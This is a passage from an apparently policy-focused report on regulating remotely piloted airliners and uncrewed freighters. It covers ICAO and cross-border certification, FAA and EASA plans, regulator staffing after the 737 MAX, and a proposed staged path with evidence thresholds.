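ICAO's drone panel has worked on integrating these aircraft since 2011. For the operating rules alone, Unmanned Airspace counts eight rounds of coordination between July 2017 and September 2021, involving about 15 expert groups. Those rules would apply from 2030, 13 years after the first round. If ICAO started on passenger rules in 2030 and took as long, they would apply in 2043. The work could go faster because the cargo rules would provide a base, but carrying passengers raises questions the panel has so far left out.

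### Why one country's certificate is not enough

A country's duty to recognise another country's certificates depends on ICAO's minimum standards, and ICAO has none for remotely piloted passenger flights. Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft that falls short of an applicable standard must have this noted on its certificate. It then needs permission from every state it enters, in addition to the permission that Article 8 requires for pilotless flights.

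Any country along a route can therefore block the flight. If a flight crosses 12 countries and each is independently 90% likely to agree, the chance that all 12 agree is 0.9¹², or 28%. The airline could fly around a country that refused, using more time and fuel, unless that country was the destination.

Recognizing another country's certification can take years even for ordinary airliners. China certified its C919, a conventional jet with two pilots, in September 2022. In April 2025, EASA's executive director expected the European review to take another three to six years. Regulators can also stop trusting each other. The FAA cleared the redesigned 737 MAX in November 2020, but EASA carried out its own test flights and cleared the plane two months later. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

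The United States and the European Union have an agreement that lets each rely on much of the other's certification work. Extending it to remotely piloted aircraft would be the quickest way to open an important international route, because their airliner rules already largely match. Both would first have to adopt compatible conditions for the control link and the automation. Conditions that each side wrote separately for its own manufacturers would be harder to reconcile later.

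### American plans

The 2024 reauthorization law put the most pressure on the FAA over small drones. It set a deadline for the Part 108 rule, which the agency missed in December 2026. The law also ordered the proposal to modernise Part 25, but it set no deadline for rules on remotely piloted airliners.

For large uncrewed aircraft, the FAA still agrees on criteria with each applicant under section 21.17(b) or adapts the existing rules for crewed aircraft. It has also paid for research towards more general rules, including the simulator experiment that compared novices with pilots. The ASTM group's work on the safety purpose of pilot requirements could also help develop such rules. Neither the research nor the ASTM work is an FAA proposal, and both concern aircraft much smaller than an airliner.

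The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act is a bill that would streamline the certification of new aircraft types by changing how the FAA and an applicant settle what the applicant must show about a new design. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Faster procedures would help most where the FAA and the company both know what good evidence looks like and only a decision is pending. They would help much less with a landing system based on machine learning, because there is no accepted method of proving that one is safe. A deadline for the FAA to reply is reasonable, because a quick refusal with reasons is more useful to a company than years of silence. Automatic approval after a deadline would be dangerous, because the least understood designs would be the most likely to still be under review when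 it passed.

### European plans

Europe has a clearer legal category for large drones. The European Union's drone regulation (2025) covers aircraft in the certified category in a different chapter from mass-produced drones with class labels. EASA's *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2024) proposed initial airworthiness rules for drones that need certification, which govern how a designer obtains approval. That process still requires a technical code, and CS-25 has no chapter on remote pilots.

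EASA has been more cautious about reducing airliner crews since its 2025 study of one-pilot cruise. Its "smart cockpit" plan could be a first stage for Europe, in which airlines collect evidence about the automation without removing any pilots. The plan gives manufacturers no date for a smaller crew.

### Regulators' staff and the 737 MAX

Governments would need more engineers to handle more rules and more applicants. If certifying the first uncrewed airliner took 50 FAA specialists seven years, five applicants at once would occupy 250 people, nearly a fifth of the agency's certification staff. The shortage would be worse in some specialties, such as machine learning, because landing gear engineers can't review a neural network and companies developing AI pay far more than governments do.

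Delegating checks to the manufacturer's employees eases the shortage and works well for seats, galleys and familiar wiring. These employees know the product better than a visiting inspector does, and the agency can spend its time on what is new.

The 737 MAX showed how delegation can fail. During development, Boeing more than quadrupled the distance that MCAS could move the tailplane in one activation, but many of the FAA engineers responsible for the aeroplane did not know this. Boeing had presented the system as a modest addition to an existing one, so the FAA did not treat it as a priority and left much of the assessment to the company. Boeing also surveyed its employees who did the FAA's checking in 2016, and 39% of those who replied perceived potential undue pressure, according to results that congressional investigators later published.

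Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and by setting penalties for managers who interfere with them. For large airliners, the agency must also check the assumptions about how people will respond before delegating the review of a critical system's safety assessment.

That last restriction would matter more for a remotely piloted airliner than for any earlier design, because nearly every critical system would depend on assumptions about what a remote pilot can see and how quickly the pilot can act. The FAA would have to check those assumptions itself, so it could delegate less of the work than on any other project, even though this one would need the most staff. Congress could weaken the restriction, but it would do better to pay for more specialists, partly through fees from applicants, as EASA does. Fees could make a regulator depend on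 its largest customers, so the fee should be the same whether or not the approval is granted.

### Where the sides disagree

Developers have a point when they argue that routine delays, such as waiting for a regulator to say which tests it will accept, make case-by-case approval slower than safety requires. But much of the delay comes from missing evidence. Applicants can't show that a control link meets international performance values, because none have been set yet.

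They also argue that delay causes deaths because automation would prevent pilots' mistakes. This argument is much stronger for small aeroplanes, which crash far more often, than for airliners. Airline accidents worldwide have killed a few hundred people in a typical recent year, so even perfect automation could save no more than that many a year. A new design slightly less safe than today's could kill as many. Automatic ground-collision and traffic avoidance have shown that much of the benefit is available with the pilots still aboard.

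Pilots' associations maintain that two people in the cockpit are essential. The evidence supports this for today's aircraft, but it can't settle the question for a design that doesn't yet exist. If the associations mean that no evidence could ever justify a change, the move from three pilots to two counts against their claim.

Diotalevi says the controllers' federation IFATCA has warned since 2018 that remotely piloted aircraft may need wider spacing. ICAO's panel ran a "stress test" of its draft rules, led by Diotalevi. At the request of ICAO's secretariat, this was a tabletop exercise that looked for gaps and unclear wording and did not assess whether the rules were safe. Governments should therefore treat the controllers' objection as open until ICAO publishes the separation study.

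Starting with cargo flights appeals to people on several sides of the debate because it takes the crew out of danger and puts no passengers at risk. The argument is good for small aircraft on quiet routes but much weaker for large freighters, which can kill people on the ground when they crash. In 1992 an El Al cargo 747 hit an apartment building in Amsterdam, killing 39 people on the ground and the four aboard. In November 2025 a UPS freighter crashed on take-off from Louisville, killing its three crew and at least 11 people on the ground.

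If a large freighter's crash killed everyone within 20,000 square metres, it would kill about 40 people in a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. To stay within one death on the ground per million flight hours, such an aircraft could crash into a suburb no more than once in 40 million hours. Cargo airlines would need reliability close to that of passenger airlines before flying uncrewed freighters from city airports.

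The remaining dispute is whether experience with cargo flights applies to passenger flights. Regulators can learn a lot from cargo flights about communication links, sensors and automatic landing, but almost nothing about dealing with smoke in the cabin, a violent passenger or an evacuation with no captain aboard.

### A staged path

Governments could move in stages, each producing evidence that the next one needs.

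| Stage | Who is newly at risk | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automation on airliners with two pilots | Nobody, if the pilots can always take over | Millions of automatic landings, with every pilot takeover explained |
| 2. Small uncrewed cargo aircraft on quiet domestic routes | A few people on the ground and in light aircraft | Measured link failures, and a safe landing after each lost link |
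| 3. The same aircraft near towns and busy airports | More people on the ground and in airliners | Reliable detection of silent aircraft, and proof that controllers can space the traffic safely |
| 4. Large uncrewed freighters | Whole neighbourhoods | A full airliner safety case, and permission from the countries on the route |
| 5. Passenger flights | Everyone aboard | Trials of fire, illness and evacuation without a pilot on board, and an ICAO passenger standard |

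The first stage would produce the most data. A thousand airliners landing automatically four times a day would make about 1.5 million landings a year. Three million landings without a failure, about two years' worth, would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a million landings. An aircraft that loses its link once in 1,000 hours needs that level of reliability. Crews now use automatic landing on only a small share of flights, so airlines would need a system that works on more runways. A major software change would restart the count. Ordinary landings would also provide little evidence of how well the system could land a damaged aeroplane.

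The second stage would produce too few lost links to supply that figure. At the same rate, a hundred cargo aircraft flying 1,000 hours each in a year would lose the link about 100 times. Even if all 100 flights landed safely, that would rule out only a failure rate above about 3%. This stage could still reveal whether the link fails for reasons nobody had listed, such as a provider's maintenance error that cuts off several aircraft at once.

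Before each stage begins, regulators should publish the conditions for moving to the next stage and the events that would stop the current one. Otherwise, a company that had already bought 50 aircraft would press the regulator to accept whatever record those aircraft had produced. An independent accident investigator should have access to all the data, including data on takeovers that ended safely.

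A government does not have to reach the fifth stage. The savings depend on one remote pilot supervising several aircraft. A single outage or storm could affect all of those aircraft at once, so the evidence would have to include simultaneous emergencies on several of them.
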